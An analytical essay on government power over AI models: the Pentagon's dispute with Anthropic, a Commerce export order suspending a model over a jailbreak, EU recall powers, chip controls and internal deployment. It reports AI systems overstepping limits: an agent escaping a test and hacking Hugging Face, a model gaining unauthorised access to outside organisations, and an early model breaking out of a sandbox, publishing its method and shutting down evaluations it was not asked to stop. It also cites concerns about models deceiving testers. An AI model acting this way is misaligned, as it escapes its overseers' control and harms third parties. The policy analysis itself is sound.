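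On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills, which gave it something new to withhold. It offered the model to selected organisations for defensive work. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos. The better model seems to have strengthened Anthropic's position more in a few weeks than two years of military reliance on the older ones did, but this does not mean that Anthropic obtained its two limits in return.

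The September ruling gave the Pentagon back some leverage. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Hegseth's order to contractors had no legal basis, but some may now stop using the products voluntarily. A contractor that uses Claude in several products may find it simpler to remove Claude from all of them than to prove that none of it reaches a military system.

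### The agreement OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The terms OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out using them to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, direct autonomous weapons or make certain high-stakes automated decisions. The models would run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. OpenAI would keep control of its safeguards, and its employees with security clearances would stay involved.

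The published wording on weapons was narrower than that summary. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Critics objected that the department writes its own policy and can change it. OpenAI replied that the contract referred to the rules as they stood at signing. A few days later, after more criticism, OpenAI added a sentence saying the Pentagon shall not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Because of the word "intentionally", the sentence does not rule out surveillance that happens as a by-product of something else.

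Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. He runs a competitor that had just lost the same customer, so his opinion needs independent support. There is some on surveillance. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued in a brief that existing law does not adequately limit surveillance with AI (ACLU, 2026). For example, an agency can buy records about Americans from commercial data brokers, and a model could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this if it is lawful.

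The two companies gave up different things.

| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI described it |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule on use | The usage policy forbids two uses outright | All lawful purposes, with limits tied largely to existing law and policy |
| Where the model runs | On partners' platforms, where Anthropic cannot see prompts | In the cloud only, with cleared OpenAI staff involved |
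| Safeguards while it runs | Training only | Training and other safeguards that OpenAI controls |
| Main weakness | Anthropic cannot detect a breach | A harmful use may not be a breach |

OpenAI's arrangement is more useful if the main danger is that somebody breaks the rules, because OpenAI may notice and can adjust its safeguards. Anthropic's clear ban is better if the main danger is a harmful use that the law allows, but only if the Pentagon keeps to it without anyone checking. A contract with both the ban and the technical control would be stronger than either.

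Outsiders don't know how OpenAI's control would work in a real disagreement. If its filters blocked a request the Pentagon considered lawful and urgent, the Pentagon could say OpenAI had broken its promise, and OpenAI could say it had reserved the right to run its own safeguards. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning about restrictions that stop government tasks would apply to OpenAI as much as to Anthropic. Michael had feared that a supplier could interfere with a model during an operation, and on paper OpenAI has more power to do that than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon accepted that power from a company that had agreed to its wording, so it seems to have objected mainly to a supplier claiming the right to decide which lawful uses were acceptable.

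### A lawful-use clause for civilian agencies

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, published a draft contract clause with a similar rule for its AI suppliers. Under the draft, a supplier would give the government an irrevocable licence to use its AI system for any lawful government purpose, and the system could not refuse to produce an answer because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The agency took comments until early April. The clause was still a draft at that point and would bind a supplier only once it was part of a contract.

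The second requirement goes further than the wording Hegseth had demanded of Anthropic. To remove a refusal, a developer has to retrain the model, which takes much more work than editing a usage policy. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help make biological weapons, but a government laboratory may have a lawful reason to study them for defence. Under the draft, Anthropic might have to build a separate version of Claude for that laboratory, and would then have to worry about who else could get hold of it.

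A clause for all agencies would also weaken developers' bargaining power. A developer that loses one department over a usage limit can still sell to the others. If every agency used the same clause, a developer with stricter limits would have to drop them or stop selling to the federal government. Large developers with many private customers could afford to refuse, but a small company that sells mainly to the government probably could not. Developers would have more bargaining power if they all insisted on the same limits, but OpenAI's agreement, announced within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, suggests that would be hard.

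## Can a government stop a model that is already in use?

In February 2026 the Pentagon failed to make Anthropic drop its last two usage limits. On 12 June the Commerce Department took only a few hours to get the company to switch off its two newest models for everyone. Anthropic had released both three days earlier. Claude Fable 5 was on sale to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 was available to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. They were the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against misuse.

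### Eighteen days in June

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. From then on the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States or working for the company. It could not reliably tell in real time which users were foreign, so it cut off Americans too. Its older models stayed available. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reported that the government gave the company 90 minutes.

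The government acted on a warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious it was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak got Fable 5 to point out some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

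Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and all of them, including Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.7, could write the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. If the result is right, attackers could still use other models for these tasks after the order took Fable 5 away from its users.

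| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary government testing of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic cuts off all users |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues to overturn the requirement |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
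| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic reopens Fable 5 to the public |

Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. In the first days, its technical staff met officials almost daily, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The company trained a new classifier, a small program that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from customers doing ordinary programming.

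Anthropic also promised to give government partners early access to any later model that clearly advances abilities relevant to national security, to provide staff and computing power for testing, and to tell them about serious jailbreaks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

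The government thus used its power over two models already in use to gain influence over models that Anthropic had not yet built. It is hard to tell how much it gained, because Anthropic had already been letting officials test its models before release for nearly two years. The government also did not gain a right to oversee the models, so if Anthropic broke its word, the obvious remedy would be another order like the one of 12 June, whose legal basis was shaky.

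### Is answering a question an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send such a letter without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, meant to keep American goods and technology away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

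The regulation names particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. A harder problem is whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user receives no technology in this sense, because the user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The Commerce Department had itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no code or technology was transferred.

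The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign rival can copy a model's abilities by distillation, so access reveals more than it seems to. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. An expert can, with effort, reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the program as a release of the technology behind it.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some answers, such as working code for an attack, might themselves count as controlled technology. That could support an order against such answers, but it is a poor justification for cutting off people who use the model to edit letters, unless Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the two uses.

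Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, has employees in Canada and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Even a good legal case would have helped Anthropic little if a new model had stayed off the market for months while the court decided, so an order can work for some time even if it is unlawful.

### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners. Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 and that the government was approving them one by one. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model,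 and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would launch GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had cleared anything, saying that companies need no permission. The 2 June order does rule out mandatory licensing. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market, so it had reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. It had also been discussing the release with officials since before the Anthropic order, so fear may not have been its main reason for agreeing.

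The delay was much less disruptive than the suspension. OpenAI lost about two weeks of wider sales, but nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6. Companies that had connected Fable 5 to their own software had to find another model overnight, as Greenberg Traurig warned its clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. But Fable 5 had been out for only three days, and Anthropic's older models were still available. Stopping a model after a year of use would presumably have been far harder.

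### What critics objected to

Much of the criticism concerned the lack of any procedure. Adam Gleave of the safety research firm FAR.AI told Axios that things felt "very ad hoc". Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. No developer can prevent every jailbreak, so Anthropic believes the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. The argument is sound but limited, since a standard could also consider how much damage each jailbreak allows.

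In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government has no proportionate remedies. For example, the Commerce Department could have given Anthropic a week to install a better classifier and required it to block all security-related requests in the meantime. This would probably have led to the same fix without disrupting most users.

Other critics thought the government was helping China. Sacks, who had sided with it against Anthropic, warned after the request to OpenAI that America was straying from the strategy that would win the AI race. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* cited two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. Barry's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag for open models suggests that they still trail. A two-week delay gives defenders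 some useful time if attackers have to wait months for a substitute, but almost none if they already have one.

The suspension also annoyed allies. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to have its own AI. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argued that the order hurt people who use such models to defend networks. Each suspension gives foreign customers another reason to prefer models whose weights they can keep. If they switch to those models, a later order would affect fewer of these customers.

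### Copies beyond the reach of an order

The order of 12 June worked because every question to Fable 5 went through computers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Anthropic is an American company, and it could turn the model off without its users' help. If the Commerce Department had sent the same letter about a model on a customer's closed network, Anthropic could only have passed the letter on to the customer. Judge Lin's order describes this limit for the version of Claude that the Pentagon was using.

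The order would have had even less effect if the weights had been published, because people could have kept using copies they had already saved. The people with the most reason to ignore an order would also have the most reason to save a copy before it took effect.

American export rules mostly do not apply to published software. Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts software that its owner has made freely available to the public. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have relied on this exemption for Fable 5, but the exemption fits published weights much better, since Fable's users never received the software. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list. The rule did not cover published weights, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

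Export controls can still apply to weights that the developer has kept private, and to the chips that any model needs. Americans also need a licence to support certain foreign military intelligence work, even with material that is otherwise exempt from export controls. An engineer in California could therefore break the law by helping a Chinese intelligence agency adapt a Llama model that the agency downloaded freely. A government has more options within its own borders, where it can forbid companies to host a model or use it for particular purposes. Graylin and Rosenwasser likewise argue that the United States cannot stop the spread of advanced AI with export controls but can regulate AI at home.

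### Europe's power to recall a model

The European Union has a clearer power than the one Commerce used. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This power has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses to 2027 and 2028, but not this power.

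*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the process is meant to escalate. The AI Office, part of the Commission, can demand documents, then test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and finally request measures. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. If Anthropic had made its June promises under this procedure, they could have become oversight rights.

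The fine may be too small to force a withdrawal. Suppose a developer makes 20 percent of its turnover in Europe and most of that comes from one model. Taking the model off the European market for a year could cost it over 10 percent of its turnover, while the largest single fine would be 3 percent. A developer that cared only about money would keep selling the model and pay the fine, unless it expected more fines or feared losing customers who did not want to use an illegal product.

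So far the Commission has mostly asked developers for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and more than 30 developers received one. On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

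In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests concerned two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

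Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. A recall is designed for products on the market, so it does little about a model that only its developer is using, and the attack on Hugging Face began with such a model. A recall also would not reach downloaded copies of an open model. Christoph adds that the AI Office has too few staff, and cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models there by 2030.

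California and New York have passed weaker laws. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to disclose information about their models and safety practices, but Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* notes that neither lets a regulator halt a deployment. An official alarmed by a report would have to act under some other law.

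### What Congress might add

Two days before it received the Commerce letter, Anthropic had published a proposal to let the federal government block AI deployments. Quartz (2026) reported that the power would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on research and development. Independent testers would examine these models for four dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control over AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the standard for blocking as a "significant risk of catastrophic harm".

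In private, Anthropic proposed giving the government less power than it had supported in public. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

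The difference between "significant" and "imminent" could decide most cases. Suppose tests suggest that a model creates a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic attack within two years. Most people would call that risk significant, but a judge could reasonably find that it was not imminent. The government would then have to wait until it had evidence that someone was preparing a particular attack. If the developer had published the weights by then, winning the case would not remove the danger.

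A strict test protects developers from arbitrary orders, and after what happened in June they have good reason to want that protection. The public evidence against Fable 5 would not have come close to showing an imminent catastrophe. But the bill would prevent a repeat only if it also stopped Commerce from using export law whenever its evidence failed the test. A court could instead allow a short pause on weaker evidence and require much stronger evidence for a long ban. This would work well for hosted models, because a developer can turn them back on if the alarm proves false.

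On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A company with billions in revenue could afford even a year of the maximum penalty for one violation, about $91 million. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) lists an "AI Kill Switch Act", which members of Congress proposed after the summer's hacks.

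Semafor reported in September that a bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Disagreements with Anthropic later delayed the bill, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. A developer that publicly asks for a blocking power can still have considerable influence over how hard that power is to use.

### Suing and investigating afterwards

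California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face four months earlier. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). This claim is about how OpenAI built and tested its agents, so it does not seem to depend on whether the company had released them. It may therefore cover internal use, which a recall power does not.

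A lawsuit is slow, however. California has to prove its case while OpenAI continues to develop and sell newer models, and OpenAI can appeal if it loses. The suit matters more as a warning to developers about what the next incident could cost them. Deployment strengthens that warning in one respect, because a company with large revenues and many customers has more to lose than a start-up. The threat of a lawsuit would not deter a developer without assets in the United States, and damages would be poor compensation for a catastrophe.

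The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had demanded documents from both companies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). It reportedly wanted records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

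The US Federal Trade Commission relies on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. It can act if a company overstates its safeguards, which gives a cautious company a reason to claim less. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app company that had misled its customers and trained facial recognition on their pictures. The company had to delete the data and the resulting models, even though the models had already been released. A similar settlement with an AI developer could permanently remove a hosted model, but it would not affect copies held by others.

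A subpoena also helps a government that does not yet know what to forbid. Companies must hand over internal records that an outside tester might never see, and officials can use them to write a better rule for the next model.

### Chips and cloud services

Even downloaded weights need a computer to run on, so a government that controls chips and data centres keeps some influence after release. Just Security calls computing power the most promising means of control, because a few firms make the chips and a few cloud companies rent them out. Most of its proposals apply before release, such as licences for very large training runs. After release, control over computing power gives a government more influence over users who need more of it.

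A government could do more to prevent a huge automated hacking campaign than to stop one person who wants help with a biological weapon, because the campaign would need far more computers. One person can run a heavily compressed copy of Mistral Large 4 on a well-equipped desktop computer, and no cloud company can do anything about that. Running 1,000 copies of a large model at the same time to search for software flaws would take 50 servers, if each eight-chip server can run 20 copies. At $30,000 a month each, the servers would cost $1.5 million a month, and whoever rents them out would know who was paying.

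A government could also forbid cloud companies to offer a particular open model. Most business customers would then switch to another one, but the ban would be hard to enforce against determined customers. A customer who rents a bare machine can load any weights onto it under any name, and the cloud company would have to inspect the machine to find out which model is running. Verifying the customer's identity would be easier.

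Foreign customers can sometimes rent chips that American rules forbid them to buy. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled technology. It would close part of this gap and give the department a stronger legal basis for another order like the one against Fable 5. Chips that a foreign company already owns would keep working, so stricter controls would limit the company's growth more than its present use. Just Security cites the view of Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that such measures can only buy time because technology eventually spreads.

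Developers are more exposed to government pressure than their users because they need new chips for every generation of models, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity. A government could use the cloud companies to press a developer that had already released its current model, even one that had published the weights. But the cloud companies have their own interests. In June, Amazon was Anthropic's investor, its supplier and a developer of competing models when its complaint led to Fable 5's removal from the market. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios that regulation, like refereeing, should never come from the players. A government that depends on Amazon for both warnings and enforcement gives a competitor a role in regulation.

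## Is public release the point at which influence is lost?

A government may lose some of its influence over a model before the model is released, because the developer has to train it first and usually uses it internally before selling it. Two US government actions nonetheless treated release as the decisive point. The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 three days after its release, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 shortly before its launch.

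### Fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what could stop governments from restraining AI development if they later decided they had to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to developing more advanced AI. The restraint he considers is a ban on training runs above a fixed amount of computation. To enforce it, governments would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that makes training cheaper, and let rival states check all of this.

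Barnett lists 15 developments that could make such a ban costly or unworkable. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Developers learn to evade the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Limits on training | | Developers train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | Better methods make training cheaper; new approaches get dangerous abilities from less training |
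| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can keep itself running |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; threats of enforcement are too weak | Society comes to depend on AI; world politics shifts | |

The five developments that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse all leave behind something people can copy, either a model's weights or knowledge of how to build one. He thinks political setbacks are easier to reverse, since a government that refuses inspectors this year may admit them next year. He considers training a dangerous model to be as hard to reverse as releasing one.

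### Why deletion may not undo training

Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could directly cause a catastrophe, if it could substantially help to build one that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. Suppose two rival states agree that a developer in one of them should delete such a model. The developer wipes its disks, but the other state cannot tell whether a copy survives elsewhere.

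Ordinary training makes this worse because it produces many copies. The developer spreads the weights over thousands of chips and regularly saves snapshots in case something goes wrong. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded every copy, someone with access to the machines might work out the weights from physical signals the chips give off. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem".

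Better chips could solve part of the problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 can already prove to a distant party that it started up with approved software. It finds a substantial but narrowing gap between this capability and a system that could withstand tampering by a state that has the chip. But even a perfect system would only show what monitored chips were running, so it could not rule out a copy of the model stored on an offline drive.

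The two states would therefore have to watch for anyone running the model, which is much harder than watching for training because running it takes so few chips. Inspectors would have to look for single machines instead of buildings full of chips.

This is a good argument about rival states, but it applies less to a government dealing with a company on its own territory. When the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum delete its models, it could threaten the company with penalties for lying and did not have to convince a foreign power. Barnett acknowledges that his analysis is less useful to governments that would accept much weaker assurance.

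Giving training and release the same rating also hides a large practical difference. While only the developer has the weights, a government knows whom to watch. If the developer has shared the weights with a few partners, the government might still stop them from spreading further, though it could not be sure it had succeeded. Once the weights were published, it would have no chance of stopping their spread.

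The ratings are Barnett's judgement rather than measurements of reversibility, and he admits that nobody can locate the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. He cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and inspectors cannot find clusters of fewer than 100, the number of chips needed would fall below that limit in 6.3 years at the slowest rate and 1.7 years at the fastest.

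Barnett concludes that governments should act early, starting with steps such as keeping track of chips and requiring developers to report new abilities. That makes sense for measures that cost little. Uncertainty about when the danger will arrive is a weaker argument for expensive measures, because a government would have to pay for them even if the danger were a decade away.

### What a company gains before outsiders know

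A developer can use a model internally for months without telling anyone. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) collects the few public examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company already had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT launched.

Before public release, rivals cannot distill the model or learn from its behaviour. The developer's staff may also have a more useful version than customers will ever get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says that companies often internally use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. They may also let an internal model change the company's code or start training runs.

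The largest potential gain from using a model internally is faster research. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation. Suppose that better methods normally cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, and that an internal model helps researchers cut it to a ninth. Since 9^0.5 = 3, the company then makes a year's progress in six months. The ninefold figure is an assumption, but a speedup like this could give a company a reason to keep its best model to itself. Outsiders might not notice, because the faster progress does not require a new data centre.

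Internal use can also weaken a regulator's bargaining position. Suppose that releasing a model while also using it internally is worth 100 to a developer, and that internal use alone is worth 10. The developer will then accept any conditions on release that reduce this value by less than 90. If internal use becomes worth 70, it will accept only conditions that reduce the value by less than 30, so the regulator has lost two thirds of its leverage before the model is released. Stix and colleagues think that the income from selling access could become small compared with the value of using a model internally. For now, leading developers still need that income to pay for computing power, so the threat to block a release is still serious.

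### Rules that begin with a release

Once a model is released, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. None of this happens when a company uses a model only internally, so regulators depend on what the company reports. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which an agency needs to know about a system before it can demand information about it.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy ask for a developer's code, training data and weights. But the department would first have to know whom to ask. The bill would also ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but the ban would apply only once the model left the developer's custody, so a company could use a powerful model internally for years without triggering it.

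The laws of California and New York cover internal use as well as release. Their main transparency reports are due when a developer makes a model available to others, but large developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. These developers must review their assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively" internally, though neither law defines that term. Regulators receive the summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law gives them an independent way to check what the companies report.

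A quarter is also a long time between reports. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company announced it six weeks later, on 7 April, so that whole period could have fallen between two quarterly reports. The model that staff use may change from one day to the next, and the company itself decides which changes are important enough to report.

Europe's AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and Kwon and Casper think this wording covers most internal use of general-purpose models. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and bills and found that many define deployment broadly enough to include internal use. But under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers have to provide the detailed report on a model's abilities and tests only when they put the model on the market. For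 a model that stays inside the company, European regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures, which may not tell them enough to act.

### What a day of testing missed

Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to test it before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic says it had never done this before in the model's system card, a public report on its abilities and risks. For 24 hours, only a small group could use the model while a team ran about a dozen sets of tests. For instance, the team replayed a week of real requests from the company's programmers and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. The team found no evidence of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead.

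The worst behaviour appeared only after staff had started using the model. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a sealed computer and send the researcher a message. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another time, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and it shut down everyone else's similar evaluations. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions, and changed the model's training in response.

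The 24-hour review missed these problems because they were rare and tended to arise in long working sessions that the tests could not imitate well. A regulator that demanded a similar review before internal use would probably miss them too. A right to see incident reports during the following weeks would be more useful, especially if the regulator could also order a pause. Anthropic fixed much of the behaviour before the model reached most outsiders, so internal use can make a later release safer.

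### Staged access in 2019 and 2026

A developer can keep some influence over a model by giving outsiders access gradually, as long as it can still stop expanding that access. OpenAI tried this with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. In February 2019 it published only the smallest version, because it feared people would use the larger ones for purposes such as writing fake news. It then published progressively larger versions, ending with the full model in November.

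OpenAI could slow its own releases but not other people's. Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate, built his own version of the full model and decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI and others. His decision gave OpenAI a few more weeks, but the delay ended in August when one other team, two graduates of Brown University, published their version using free computing from Google. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field, Shevlane finds that staged release depends on coordination.

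The danger was also much vaguer in 2019. *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the system card, describes the delay of GPT-2 as a general precaution by a company that did not know what its model could do. Anthropic had a specific reason for caution with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

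Project Glasswing gave the model to 11 partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access too. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that about 150 more organisations would join once they had met Anthropic's security requirements.

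OpenAI published weights at each step of its release, so it could not undo any of them. Anthropic instead hosted Mythos Preview on its own service and through cloud companies, so it could have cut off a partner that broke the rules. Staged access was still not fully secure, since someone reportedly broke in through a contractor's account.

Like OpenAI before it, Anthropic could not control what other developers built. In June it expected many of them to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Its restraint could therefore give defenders only a temporary head start.

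Nobody outside Anthropic was entitled to that restraint either. The company said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk, had not required it to limit the release. The policy also promises a public discussion of the risks when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. Anthropic published one on 7 April. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this was too late, because the launch partners had received the model well before then. Anthropic's announcement says that many partners had already been using it for several weeks. The dispute is over whether giving a model to a few partners counts as releasing it, which Anthropic decides for itself because the policy is voluntary.

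### Who benefits from a delay?

When a developer withholds a model from the public, its staff and chosen partners can still use it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, argues that delaying release can do more harm than good unless the developer also slows its research and internal use. The essay is mainly about models that can do AI research. Such a model helps build its successor, so if it has harmful goals or secretly serves a few people, it may pass on those goals or loyalties. By the time the successor is ready for release, it may be too late to block it, since it could already be powerful enough to deceive its testers or escape.

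A delay also leaves a small group with abilities that nobody else has. Other companies, researchers and voters learn less about what is coming and have less time to prepare. According to the essay, sharing the model with selected partners probably doesn't solve this. Project Glasswing partly supports this view. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced tools for cyber defence, but about 200 organisations had access or were about to get it. The partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, while many smaller competitors had no access.

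The main reply is that some abilities are too easy to misuse. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to the public in February, attackers could have used it to find the same flaws before anyone had repaired them. By June, defenders were struggling more to check and fix flaws than to find them, so they needed time more than the model. The benefits also reached far beyond the partners, since Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations joining in June could affect more than 100 million people.

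The essay acknowledges that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but calls the effect over one to five years unclear, because wider access also helps defenders and reveals dangers sooner. It still argues that releasing Mythos soon after training would have been better, on the grounds that the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. That is a very high threshold for delaying a release, since a wave of attacks on hospitals and banks would fall short of it and still justify a delay of some months.

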